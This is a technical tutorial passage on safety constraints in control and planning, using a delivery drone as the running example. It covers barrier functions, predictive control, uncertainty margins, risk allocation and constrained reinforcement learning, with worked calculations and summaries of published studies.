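A control barrier function turns a safe set into a limit on the next action. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. In every state in the set, some available action must satisfy

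ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. (The general definition allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of αh.)

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem from the 1940s, which requires only that h not decrease at the boundary. Some later methods required this everywhere in the set, which would make the drone brake fully whenever it moves toward the fence, however far away the fence is.

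The drone's barrier is its spare stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Let u be its acceleration toward the fence. Then d falls at rate v and v rises at rate u, so

ḣ = −v − vu/a

Substituting this into the condition and rearranging gives, for v > 0,

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

At d = 30 m and v = 12 m/s, the drone needs 18 m to stop, so h = 12 m. The setting of α then determines what it may do:

| α (per second) | Limit on acceleration at 30 m | Distance at which a drone cruising at 12 m/s must start braking |
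|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | must brake at 2 m/s² or more | 42 m |
| 1 | may not speed up | 30 m |
| 2 | may accelerate at up to 4 m/s² | 24 m |

The recoverable set is the same in all three rows. A smaller α makes the drone slow down earlier, which lengthens the flight but leaves more room for error. A drone holding a steady speed has to start braking when its spare distance falls to v/α, the distance it covers in 1/α seconds. With α = 1, it starts braking at the same point as a drone that has to allow for a one-second delay. This does not protect it against an actual one-second delay, because it brakes gently at first and uses up the spare distance. A designer who expects a delay should include it in h.

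The safety filter from the first section can apply this bound by reducing any proposed acceleration that exceeds it. When h reaches zero, the bound is −4 m/s², which is the drone's maximum braking. A barrier of h = d would not work because its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust until the drone was already moving too fast.

Ames and colleagues add that a controller that also satisfies the condition outside the set will bring the system back if noise pushes it out. The example drone cannot rely on this, because when h is negative and the drone is moving toward the fence, the formula requires braking harder than 4 m/s².

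Finding a valid h is harder for other vehicles. Ames and colleagues describe one method that starts with a known evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and sets h to the smallest margin the vehicle would have while carrying it out. For the drone, full braking gives the same h as before. Braking at only 2 m/s² would also give a safe envelope, but a smaller one than necessary, because the drone would need 36 m of clearance at 12 m/s instead of 18 m.

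*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) shows why the barrier has to account for how hard a vehicle can brake. In a simulation of cruise control, a car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. A barrier based only on this gap kept the car far enough back, but the controller exceeded the intended limits on acceleration and braking. The paper derives two barriers that account for limited braking. One describes the largest safe set under a simplified model of the car, and the other has a simpler formula but a smaller safe set. Both kept the required gap without exceeding the force limits, and the first let the car follow more closely.

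The paper also uses a barrier of almost the same form as the drone's to keep a car in its lane. The distance to the edge of the lane replaces the distance to the fence, and sideways speed replaces forward speed. In simulation at 27.7 m/s on a curved road, the car stayed within 0.9 m of the centre without exceeding 0.3 g of sideways acceleration.

### Model predictive control with a terminal set

A barrier function limits one action at a time. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the new state. It can balance progress against energy use, but only within a short horizon, so a plan can satisfy every limit within that horizon and still end in a state that the drone cannot recover from.

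Suppose the drone plans two seconds ahead in one-second steps and prefers to keep its speed:

| Time | Distance from the fence | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Is there a legal two-second plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 55 m | 20 m/s | 50 m | yes, holding speed |
| 1 s | 35 m | 20 m/s | 50 m | yes, but only by braking |
| 2 s | 17 m | 16 m/s | 32 m | no |

After one second, the drone was already unable to recover, although the planner still found a legal plan. A longer planning horizon would reveal the problem sooner but take more computation, and a fixed horizon does not by itself guarantee safety for all future time.

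The standard remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states from which the agent can stay within its limits forever. For the drone, this could be the recoverable set, d ≥ v²/(2a). The plan to hold speed from 55 m is inadmissible because it ends 15 m from the fence at 20 m/s. Braking for two seconds is admissible because it ends 23 m from the fence at 12 m/s, which leaves 5 m more than the drone needs to stop.

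This requirement also guarantees that the next planning problem has a solution, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility. After the drone carries out the first step of a plan, the remaining steps are still legal. They end in the terminal set, where some action keeps the drone in the set, so the planner can add that action to the end and have a complete legal plan for the new problem. The planner may also find a better one.

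A penalty on the final state would not give the same guarantee. The simplest terminal set requires the drone to be stationary at the end of every plan, but with a two-second horizon and braking at 4 m/s², this would limit its speed to 8 m/s. The recoverable set is the least restrictive terminal set that still gives the guarantee.

The argument assumes that the model is accurate and that the limits stay the same between plans. If a temporary no-fly zone appears, the old plan may end in a state that is no longer safe. Derajić studied robots that observe new obstacles as they move and use neural networks to update the terminal set. In simulations and hardware tests, the robots avoided collisions better than they did with purely geometric limits, especially when the planning horizon was short. Because the networks make errors, these results do not guarantee safety.

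### Gatekeeper: keeping a backup plan ready

Optimising a trajectory in every cycle can be slow, and a solver may fail to find a legal plan even when one exists. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) presents an algorithm that needs a backup set, which is a region where a known controller can keep the vehicle safe for ever, and a way to compute manoeuvres that lead into it. The algorithm does not need the full recoverable set or a full optimisation.

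The algorithm sits between the planner and the low-level controller. In each cycle:

1. The planner supplies a nominal trajectory, which may break the limits.
2. Gatekeeper constructs candidate trajectories that follow the nominal one up to a switch time and then carry out a backup manoeuvre.
3. It simulates each candidate until it reaches the backup set, and discards any that break a limit on the way.
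4. It commits to the best remaining candidate. If there are none, the vehicle continues on the trajectory from an earlier cycle, including its backup manoeuvre.

Suppose the drone is 100 m from the fence and the planner proposes to hold 20 m/s for five seconds, which would take it to the fence at full speed. The backup manoeuvre is to brake and hover, and we assume hovering is safe. The drone needs 50 m to stop, so the latest safe switch time is 2.5 seconds. Gatekeeper commits to 2.5 seconds of the proposed flight followed by braking. If, a second later, the planner proposes a turn that passes the check, the drone makes the turn instead of braking. If the planner software crashes, the drone brakes and stops inside the fence.

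The guarantee holds if the first committed trajectory is safe and the model is accurate. Each check covers a finite time, which is enough because the vehicle can stay in the backup set once it gets there.

Agrawal and Panagou also bound how much performance this costs. They measure the cost J of a trajectory by adding up its deviation L from the nominal trajectory over the planning horizon. Where the two trajectories are the same, L is zero, and otherwise it is positive. If t_s is the switch time and t_end is the end of the horizon, then

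J(committed) − J(best safe trajectory) ≤ ∫ L dt, from t_s to t_end

The bound holds because the committed trajectory has no cost before the switch, which makes the integral its entire cost, and the cost of the best safe trajectory is at least zero. Gatekeeper can compute the bound during flight.

In the example, if L is 1 for every second that the drone departs from the proposed trajectory, the bound is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 seconds. The actual loss is zero, because no safe trajectory could follow the proposed one for longer. The bound can therefore overstate the loss considerably. It also covers only one planning horizon and treats the nominal trajectory as ideal, so it does not measure any loss from a poor choice of route.

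Agrawal and Panagou tested the algorithm in a simulation of three vehicles flying in formation past 24 zones they had to avoid. The vehicles could not fly slower than 80% of their top speed, so they could not stop. Their backup manoeuvre was to join the leader's path. A separate planner had already established, in about 13 seconds, that this path was safe.

| Method | Did any vehicle enter a zone? | Total computing time |
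|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | no | 3.61 s |
| Control barrier filter | yes | 9.49 s |
| Trajectory optimisation | yes | 302.65 s |

Gatekeeper deviated from the intended formation about as much as trajectory optimisation did, and less than the barrier filter. The barrier filter slowed the vehicles near the zones and even altered the leader's path, which was safe but approached the zones too quickly to satisfy the barrier condition.

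The comparison is somewhat unfair to barrier functions. Agrawal and Panagou took their barriers from the functions that define the zones, and acknowledge that these may not be valid for vehicles with limited speed and turning. When the filter found no admissible action, they let it violate the barrier condition by as little as possible. A properly constructed barrier might have kept the vehicles out of the zones, but finding one for 24 zones at once is difficult, whereas gatekeeper only needed a safe path for the vehicles to join. The simulation also left out disturbances, and it ignored collisions between vehicles, which matter when several retreat to the same path.

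## Margins for uncertainty and what they cost

A drone rarely uses exactly the energy its planner predicted, which matters because the best plan often runs right up to a limit. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a shortest path that passes so close to a no-fly zone that a tiny disturbance can push the aircraft inside. Designers therefore tighten each limit by a margin to allow for errors and disturbances.

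Suppose a delivery to a customer r km away uses on average 8r% of the battery, including the flight home, with a standard deviation of 0.8r%. The standard deviation is proportional to distance, as it would be if a single cause, such as a cold battery, affected the whole flight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the drone can use its entire charge. With no margin, 8r = 100, so the operator can serve everyone within 12.5 km, an area of 491 km². But a drone sent to the edge of that circle has a 50% chance of running out of charge before it gets home.

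### Worst-case bounds

The simplest margin covers the largest error the designer considers possible. If no flight uses over 40% more charge than the average, the operator can require 1.4 × 8r ≤ 100. This gives a radius of 8.9 km and keeps 51% of the service area. No drone runs out of charge as long as the bound is correct, and the designer doesn't need to know how likely a bad flight is.

The drawback is that the margin is the same whether a 40% overrun happens every week or once in a decade. The bound is also hard to establish, because test flights show only the worst overrun so far.

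### Tubes around a nominal path

Tube methods account for the drone's ability to correct errors during the flight, which a worst-case bound on the whole flight ignores. The planner computes a nominal path, and a feedback controller steers the drone back toward it after each disturbance. If the disturbances are bounded, the drone stays within a tube around the nominal path, and the planner only has to keep that tube inside the limits.

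In the battery example, the nominal path is the planned charge over the course of the flight. Divide the flight into 2 km stretches, each of which should use 8 points of charge (percentage points of the full battery) and could use up to 3.2 more. Suppose the drone can recover a tenth of its accumulated overrun during the next stretch by flying at a more economical speed. The largest possible overrun e then follows

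e_next = 0.9e + 3.2

After ten stretches, e is about 21 points, compared with 32 without corrections. Requiring 8r + e ≤ 100 gives a radius of 9.9 km, which covers 63% of the area allowed when e is zero.

The guarantee now depends on the corrections as well as the bound. Near the end of a bad flight, the drone has to save about 2 points per stretch, almost a fifth of what it would otherwise use. The planner must also leave some room within the limits on speed and thrust, or the drone may be unable to make the correction.

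Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) note in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* that tube-based methods can still be overly conservative, because they also plan for the worst case and often neglect probabilities.

### Chance constraints

A chance constraint is a limit that must hold with at least a stated probability. Ono and colleagues' planner accepts such limits directly. In their example, passengers in a small aircraft want to reach their destination within 30 minutes, with at most a 0.001% chance of entering a no-fly zone or a storm.

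For the delivery drone, the constraint is

P(energy used ≤ 100) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the permitted risk. If energy use follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), this is equivalent to

8r + z × 0.8r ≤ 100

Here z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. The margin is z times the standard deviation, and the radius is 12.5/(1 + 0.1z).

| Risk on a flight to the edge | z | Radius | Share of the area | Radius without assuming a bell curve | Share of the area |
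|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no margin) | 0 | 12.5 km | 100% | – | – |
| 5% | 1.64 | 10.7 km | 74% | 8.7 km | 49% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 9.5 km | 58% | 3.0 km | 6% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 8.5 km | 46% | 0.12 km | 0.01% |

At 1,000 flights a day to the edge, a 0.1% risk per flight means losing one drone a day on average, while a one-in-a-million risk means losing one about every three years. Moving to the lower risk gives up 12% of the original area, which seems a small loss for a thousandfold reduction in risk.

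It is cheap only because the bell curve's tails are so thin. Suppose energy use instead follows a distribution with the same average and standard deviation but heavier tails, such as Student's t with four degrees of freedom. The margins in the table would then give these risks:

| Intended risk | Actual risk with heavier tails |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.13%, or about 1 in 800 |

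The assumption hardly matters when the intended risk is 5%, but when it is one in a million, the actual risk is over a thousand times higher. Testing is unlikely to confirm that the risk is below one in a million, because the operator would need about three million flights without a failure to be 95% confident of that.

The last two columns of the first table use Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the average and the standard deviation. Its margin of √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations is valid for every distribution with a finite average and standard deviation. At a risk of one in a million, this margin shrinks the service area to a circle 124 m in radius. Dai and colleagues recommend testing autonomous systems against the worst distribution in a set, because rare conditions can dominate the harm. The choice of set matters a great deal, since including every distribution with the right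 average and standard deviation leaves almost no service area here at low risks.

Reducing the uncertainty can help more than accepting extra risk. If better forecasts halved the standard deviation, the operator could serve 75% of the area at a risk of 0.1%. With the original forecasts, it would have to accept a risk of 5% to serve about as much.

Errors that follow a bell curve also have no maximum size, so a drone that responds to every error could need an arbitrarily large correction. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg therefore apply chance constraints to the control inputs as well as to the vehicle's position.

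### Conformal prediction from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the margin from past errors without assuming they follow a particular distribution. The operator takes n past flights and divides the energy each one used by the predicted amount. For a permitted risk α, the operator sorts these ratios from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 100 flights and a risk of 5%, this is the 96th smallest. If that ratio is 1.17, the operator plans for 17% more energy than predicted, and the radius is 10.7 km.

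The guarantee holds because, if the next flight resembles the earlier ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places are above the 96th smallest past ratio, so the next ratio has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. The argument fails if conditions change, for example if the past flights were in summer and the next is in winter.

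The method needs data from at least 999 past flights to give a finite margin for a risk of 0.1%, and from at least 999,999 for a risk of one in a million. The bell curve can give a margin for risks this small from far fewer flights, but only by extrapolating beyond what anyone has observed.

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, applied the method to whole planning problems. In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to reach a goal among five randomly placed obstacles. Its planner used a neural network trained on motion data without disturbances, but the simulated flights included random disturbances. For each of 100 calibration problems, they generated 10 plans and recorded the largest distance between the predicted and actual states. They used these distances to set a margin, then enlarged the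 obstacles and shrank the goal by that amount.

On new problems, about 80% of the plans succeeded when the target was 30%, and all of them succeeded when the target was 90%. Plans made without a margin succeeded about 55% of the time. The success rates exceed the targets partly because a drone can stray further than the margin without hitting anything. However, the planner found plans for fewer problems as the margin grew, and the success rates cover only the problems it found plans for.

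The theory requires the largest error over every possible plan, so using 10 plans per problem is an approximation. The guarantee also holds only on average across problems. If nine days in ten are calm and the rest are windy, a delivery service could meet a 95% target by succeeding on 99% of flights on calm days and only 59% on windy days. An operator who cares about windy days would need to calibrate for them separately. An agent can also learn its margins from live data, but it then has to stay safe while it is still learning.

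### How caution compounds

A flight must meet many limits at many moments, and the operator usually wants to cap the total risk of breaking any of them. The standard approach uses Boole's inequality, under which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. A planner can therefore divide the permitted risk among the limits.

Suppose a planner divides a total risk of 1% equally over 50 time steps. Each step gets 0.02%, and the margin at each step rises from 2.33 to 3.54 standard deviations. If the errors at different steps are independent, this caution is justified, because the 50 risks combine to 0.995%, almost all of the 1% allowed.

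If the errors are related, much of the margin is wasted. Suppose the planner checks the battery at 50 evenly spaced points during the flight, the last on landing. If the battery is empty at any checkpoint, it will also be empty at the last one, so only the last check matters.

| How the planner handles a 1% total risk | Radius | Share of the area |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only the last checkpoint | 10.1 km | 66% |
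| Divides the risk equally among 50 checkpoints | 9.2 km | 55% |
| Divides the risk in the best way Boole's inequality allows | 10.0 km | 64% |

With the equal split, the actual risk is 0.02%, a fiftieth of what the operator permitted. The best split gives most of the risk to the last few checkpoints, but still loses a little area because it counts running out of charge at two checkpoints as two separate failures. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) criticises Boole's inequality for ignoring correlations between such failures, and *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) suggests replacing it with sharper bounds.

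Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, describe an algorithm that improves the split step by step:

1. Divide the risk equally and compute the best plan.
2. Calculate the actual risk of breaking each limit under that plan.
3. Where the plan stays well clear of a limit, reduce that limit's share toward the actual risk.
4. Divide the risk this frees among the limits that the plan presses against, and compute a new plan. Repeat until the cost stops falling.

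In a simulation of one spacecraft approaching another, the total permitted risk was 3%. The equal split used only 1.23%, while the improved split used 2.998% but reduced the cost of the manoeuvre only slightly.

A planner can sometimes reduce the margin without extra optimisation. A drone avoiding a square no-fly zone has to be beyond only one of the zone's four sides at a time. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) points out that the planner therefore doesn't have to allocate any of the risk to the inequalities for the other three sides. Over 50 steps, this reduces the margin from 3.89 to 3.54 standard deviations.

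### The price of robustness

A worst-case bound assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) instead lets the designer choose a number Γ, and the plan must work even if any Γ of those quantities take their worst values together.

Suppose a flight has ten legs, each of which uses 5% of the battery on average and 7% at worst. The planner has to budget 50 + 2Γ:

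| Γ | Battery needed | Service radius with the same percentage margin | Share of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5 km | 100% |
| 4 | 58% | 10.8 km | 74% |
| 10 | 70% | 8.9 km | 51% |

When the legs differ, the planner has to allow for the Γ largest possible overruns, which depend on the route it chooses. Bertsimas and Sim showed that the protected version of a linear program is also a linear program, so it remains practical to solve.

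They also bounded the risk that more than Γ legs' worth of trouble occurs. If the errors on the n legs are independent and symmetric around their averages, then

P(the flight exceeds its budget) ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n)

For Γ = 4 and n = 10, the bound is 45%, which is very loose. A sharper bound in the same paper gives 17%, and if each leg's use is equally likely to be anywhere between 3% and 7%, the actual probability is 1.3%. Even at Γ = 10, where the budget covers every leg at its worst, the simple formula gives 0.7% instead of zero.

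A designer who relied on this formula for a 1% risk would need Γ = 9.6, so the plan would be almost as cautious as one built for the worst case. With 1,000 independent quantities, Γ = 96 would be enough, less than a tenth of them. The formula is therefore more useful for a large schedule than for a single flight. It also holds only if the quantities vary independently. A cold battery increases energy use on all ten legs, and only Γ = 10 fully protects against that.

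### Shadow prices and exact penalties

In the battery example, the shadow price is the service area that the operator gains from one more point of usable charge. The objective is the service area A, and the limit is the available charge B, normally 100 points. At a risk of 0.1%, each kilometre of radius requires 8 + 3.09 × 0.8 = 10.47 points, so

A = π(B/10.47)²

The shadow price is the derivative of A with respect to B, which is 2A/B. With A = 286 km² and B = 100, this is about 5.7 km² per percentage point of battery. The operator can use this figure to compare improvements. One more point of usable charge adds as much area as raising the permitted risk from 0.10% to about 0.15%, so a slightly better battery could be more attractive than accepting more risk.

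As the first section mentioned, a penalty can replace a hard limit once it reaches the shadow price, though not in every problem. To see why, suppose the planner may exceed the limit by t units but pays c for each one. Let v(t) be the best objective it can achieve before paying, and let λ be the shadow price. If each further unit brings no more benefit than the one before, v(t) is at most v(0) + λt. After the penalty, the planner has at most

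v(0) − (c − λ)t

When c is greater than λ, exceeding the limit always makes the planner worse off, so it stays within the limit. Engineers call this an exact penalty.

The service area does not meet this condition, because each additional kilometre of radius adds a larger ring than the last. Suppose the penalty is 6 km² per point, slightly more than the shadow price. Staying within the limit gives 286 km². Extending the radius to 12.5 km exceeds the limit by 30.9 points but still gives 491 − 6 × 30.9 = 306 km² after the penalty, so the planner breaks the limit. If 12.5 km is the largest radius it can choose, the penalty has to exceed about 6.6 km² per point to prevent this. If there is no largest radius, no fixed penalty per point will keep the planner within the limit. A penalty just above the shadow price would work if customers were concentrated near the depot, so that each extra kilometre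 reached fewer of them.

An infinite penalty avoids the problem. *Energy-Optimized Planning in Non-Uniform Wind Fields with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (Duan, Achermann and colleagues, 2024) assigns an infinite penalty to any path through wind that the aircraft cannot handle. This works because its planner generates many candidate paths and compares them. A solver that relies on gradual changes in the penalty could not use an infinite one to work out how to return to a legal path.

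Penalties are even less reliable for controlling the probability of failure. Ono and colleagues note that planners often assign a large negative value to breaking a limit, but that this cannot guarantee a bound on the probability of a violation.

### Choosing the margin as an optimisation problem

Choosing an envelope can be written as two nested problems. The inner problem finds the best plan for a given set of margins m₁, m₂ and so on:

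V(m) = maximum of J(plan) subject to gᵢ(plan) + mᵢ ≤ 0 for every i

The outer problem chooses the margins:

maximise V(m) subject to total risk ≤ ε

With only one limit, the best margin is the smallest one that meets the risk cap. For the battery, with a cap of 0.1%, that is 3.09 standard deviations.

With several limits, the outer problem also has to divide the risk among them. Allowing a little more risk on one limit lets the planner reduce that limit's margin, and the shadow price gives the value of the reduction. At the best division, a little more risk is worth the same on every binding limit. If it were worth more on one of them, the planner could improve the plan by moving some risk there. A better division sometimes saves little, partly because moving risk to a limit with a low shadow price hardly improves the plan.

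Pilipovsky and Tsiotras use this two-stage structure in their algorithm, where the outer stage adjusts the risks and the inner stage computes the plan. They cite an earlier proof that the outer problem is convex. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg are more sceptical of two-stage methods that also optimise the feedback law. Because each stage holds the other's choices fixed, they see no guarantee of reaching even a locally optimal solution. They propose preparing several feedback laws in advance and using binary variables to select one, so that a single solver can choose the law and divide the risk together.

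Neither approach determines what the risk cap should be, which depends on the harm a failure would cause and who would bear it. The outer problem also needs a trustworthy estimate of risk, because solving it will select a margin that is too small if an error makes that margin look safe. NASA researchers faced a similar trade-off when they studied how large to make the blocks of airspace reserved for drones.

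### Evidence from drone missions in changing wind

In *Energy-Constrained Delivery of Goods with Drones Under Varying Wind Conditions* (2020), Betti Sorbelli, Corò and colleagues simulated how different rules for using the battery affect deliveries, using a month of wind records from 12 weather stations in Corsica. The stations were too far apart for the drone, so the researchers divided the distances by ten and assumed that the wind changed every 15 minutes instead of every hour. The simulated drone had eight rotors and carried a 2 kg parcel at 10 m/s.

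The destinations fell into three groups. The drone could make a round trip to "green" destinations even in the worst wind considered, but could not make one to "black" destinations even in the best. For "gray" destinations, it depended on the wind. On one of the route networks, 88% of the destinations were gray with a full battery, so a drone kept to a worst-case envelope could have served at most 12% of them.

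They then compared two main rules for the gray destinations. The first was a go/no-go check that used the wind at departure to calculate the energy needed for the round trip, and cancelled the mission if the battery was too small. The second always launched the drone and recalculated the lowest-energy route at each waypoint, but did not check whether the drone had enough energy to finish.

| Battery | Rule | Cancelled | Delivered and returned | Delivered but did not return | Ran out before delivery |
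|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Go/no-go check | 9% | 90% | 1% | 0% |
| Full | Replanning | – | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Half | Go/no-go check | 44% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Half | Replanning | – | 56% | 39% | 5% |

The go/no-go check did not reduce the share of successful round trips at either battery level. It mostly cancelled missions on which the replanning drone would have been lost. Replanning delivered more parcels, but with half a battery it lost 44% of the drones. The check was clearly better for an operator that needs its drones to return, and it served far more destinations than a worst-case envelope could have.

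This result depends on how quickly the wind changes. In a separate test with randomly generated winds, short missions and about 30% of the battery, replanning succeeded on more than 70% of missions, compared with 40% for the check. In that test, the wind at departure was probably a poorer guide to the rest of the flight.

The study also did not test the most promising combination, which is replanning the route within an energy limit that includes a margin. The go/no-go rule had no margin and never changed the route, while the replanning rule had no energy limit. Neither rule let the drone turn back when it used more energy than expected. Betti Sorbelli and colleagues suggest adding that in future work. Even with the go/no-go rule and a full battery, about 1 in 90 of the drones that took off did not return. That is about ten times the 0.1% risk in the service-area example, so a real operator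 would probably want a margin as well.

Planning with wind information can also reduce the energy a flight needs. In simulations by Duan and colleagues of a fixed-wing drone in a wind that varied by location, the shortest path required 94.5 kJ when the wind speed was 5 m/s, while a path planned for the wind required about 74.5 kJ. At 2 m/s, the difference was less than 2%. They gave the planner exact wind data and assumed that the wind stayed constant over time, so an operator working from a forecast would still need a margin for forecast errors.

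## Keeping trained policies inside the envelope

The planners in the earlier sections compute a new plan for each flight. With a trained policy, most of the computation happens during training, so the agent can choose each action almost instantly. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns such a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator that returns a number called a reward after each action. Training adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more total reward become more likely.

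### A budget for the average cost

The standard way to add limits to reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, such as 1 for every second inside a no-fly zone, and the designer sets a budget d for the total:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over many runs. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

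Such a budget limits only the average. In the earlier example, a drone flying at 6 m/s takes 167 seconds to cross the square no-fly zone. If the budget is 2 seconds per flight, without discounting, a policy that flies straight through the zone once in every 100 flights meets it, with an average of 1.67 seconds. A policy that clips a corner for 3 seconds on every flight exceeds it, although some operators would prefer that policy.

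The optimal policy may also use up the budget for little gain. In the first section's example, the detour was worth 10 units and the illegal shortcut 13. With a budget of 0.01 entries per flight, the best policy takes the shortcut at random on 1% of flights, which raises the average reward from 10 to 10.03. Discounting weakens the limit further. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a second, a breach 200 seconds into the flight counts 13% as much as one at the start.

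An average can also hide a high risk in one situation. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally common situations, A and B. A risky plan earns 1.0 and breaks a limit 60% of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and breaks a limit never in A and 10% of the time in B. Standing down earns 0.3 and is always safe.

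| Requirement | Best choice in A | Best choice in B | Average reward | Violations in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | risky | risky | 1.00 | 60% |
| At most 5% violations on average | cautious | cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| At most 5% for the plan chosen in each situation | cautious | stand down | 0.55 | 0% |

The stricter requirement reduces the reward by almost a third, and the loss can be larger when the agent has to learn the risks for itself. It takes at least 59 trials without a violation to be 95% confident that the cautious plan's risk in A is at most 5%. An agent that avoids anything unproven may never run those trials. It would then stand down everywhere and earn 0.3 with no violations.

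### Lagrangian training

Lagrangian methods turn the budget into a penalty and adjust the penalty's weight λ during training. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
2. Raise λ if the cost is over the budget, and lower it if the cost is under.
3. Improve the policy's score on reward minus λ times cost.

The rule for the second step is

λ_new = max(0, λ + α(average cost − d))

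where α sets how fast the weight changes. Take the shortcut example again, with α = 1, a budget of 0.01 and a starting weight of zero, and suppose that training finds the best policy in every round. The shortcut pays until λ exceeds 3, so the policy takes it on every flight for the first four rounds, while λ climbs to 3.96. The policy then switches to the detour, and λ falls by 0.01 per round. After 97 rounds it drops below 3, and the policy returns to the shortcut for one round. The average over many rounds is close to the budget, but each individual policy enters the zone on every flight or on none.

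Real training changes the policy more gradually, which should soften these swings. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) still found that the penalty often overcorrected or undercorrected. They also point out that a Lagrangian method guarantees only that the final policy meets the budget, not the policies along the way. This may be acceptable in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody, but it is a serious drawback for an agent that learns on real equipment.

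### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, to keep every policy during training close to the budget. Each update works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate how small changes to the network's weights would affect the reward and the cost.
2. Find the change that most improves the reward while keeping the estimated cost within the budget and the new policy close to the old one.
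3. If no such change exists, ignore the reward and reduce the cost.
4. Shorten the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the limits.

The second step solves a small optimisation problem:

maximise gᵀΔ subject to (C − d) + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Δ is the change in the weights, C is the current cost, and g and b are the gradients of the reward and the cost. The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's choices, and δ limits how much those choices can change. Engineers call the set of weight changes within this limit a trust region.

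CPO has a worst-case guarantee for an exact version of this update, without sampling error:

cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and the old policy choose the rest. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a policy that is unsafe at every step has a discounted cost of only 100, so the bound is useless once ε exceeds about 0.07. The bound explains why small updates are safer, but it does not guarantee that a particular policy is safe.

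In practice, CPO did better than the bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area, and on robots that collected apples among bombs. CPO kept unsafe behavior close to the allowed limit in every task. Fixed penalties were much harder to set. For a four-legged robot in the circle task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very large violations, while with a weight of 5 the policy never learned to earn any reward.

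*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) also added a margin by counting the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon toward the policy's limit. This almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. A later method, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), kept the trust region but aimed to satisfy the limit at every state with high probability, instead of on average.

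### What later comparisons found

The robot tasks had smooth dynamics and few limits. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight constrained training methods on industrial planning problems, where many limits interact and some decisions are yes or no. This table gives the average amount of violation per test run for three of them. The allowed amount was 25, and the units differ between tasks.

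| Task | CPO | Trust region with Lagrangian penalty | Soft actor-critic with Lagrangian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maintenance scheduling | 30 | 20 | 11,461 |
| Maintenance with random failures | 8 | 21 | 11,521 |
| Power station scheduling | 6 | 9 | 153 |
| Grid storage | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Blending | 190 | 190 | 33,597 |
| Production scheduling, simpler version | 71 | 71 | 80 |
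| Production scheduling, detailed version | 71 | 71 | 81 |

Combining a trust region with a Lagrangian penalty did best, meeting the budget in five of the eight tasks. None of the eight methods met the budget in the other three. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this to limits that switch on or off abruptly, so that a tiny change in an action can make a legal schedule illegal. Gradient-based training works poorly on such problems.

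Meeting the budget did not guarantee a useful policy either. In power station scheduling, two methods broke no limits, but one had operating costs about 12% above the optimum and the other's were nearly three times the optimum. The benchmark's designers could calculate the optimum with an ordinary solver that strictly enforces every limit. For a problem of this size with a known model, a solver therefore seems a better choice than a trained policy.

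Bagci and colleagues compared average budgets with stricter limits in a military wargame simulator. Their policies either chose a complete plan for an air strike, including routes and timing, or stood down. A mission counted as a violation if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survived, if a surviving one returned with less than 15% of its fuel, or if one entered closed airspace. The researchers trained each method three times on 8,000 missions across five scenarios, with a permitted violation rate of 5%.

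The researchers' own method restricts the policy to a "certified set" of plans. It trains five classifiers to predict each plan's risk and admits a plan only if the highest of the five predictions is acceptable. The researchers tested each policy's most likely plan and plans sampled from the policy's probabilities.

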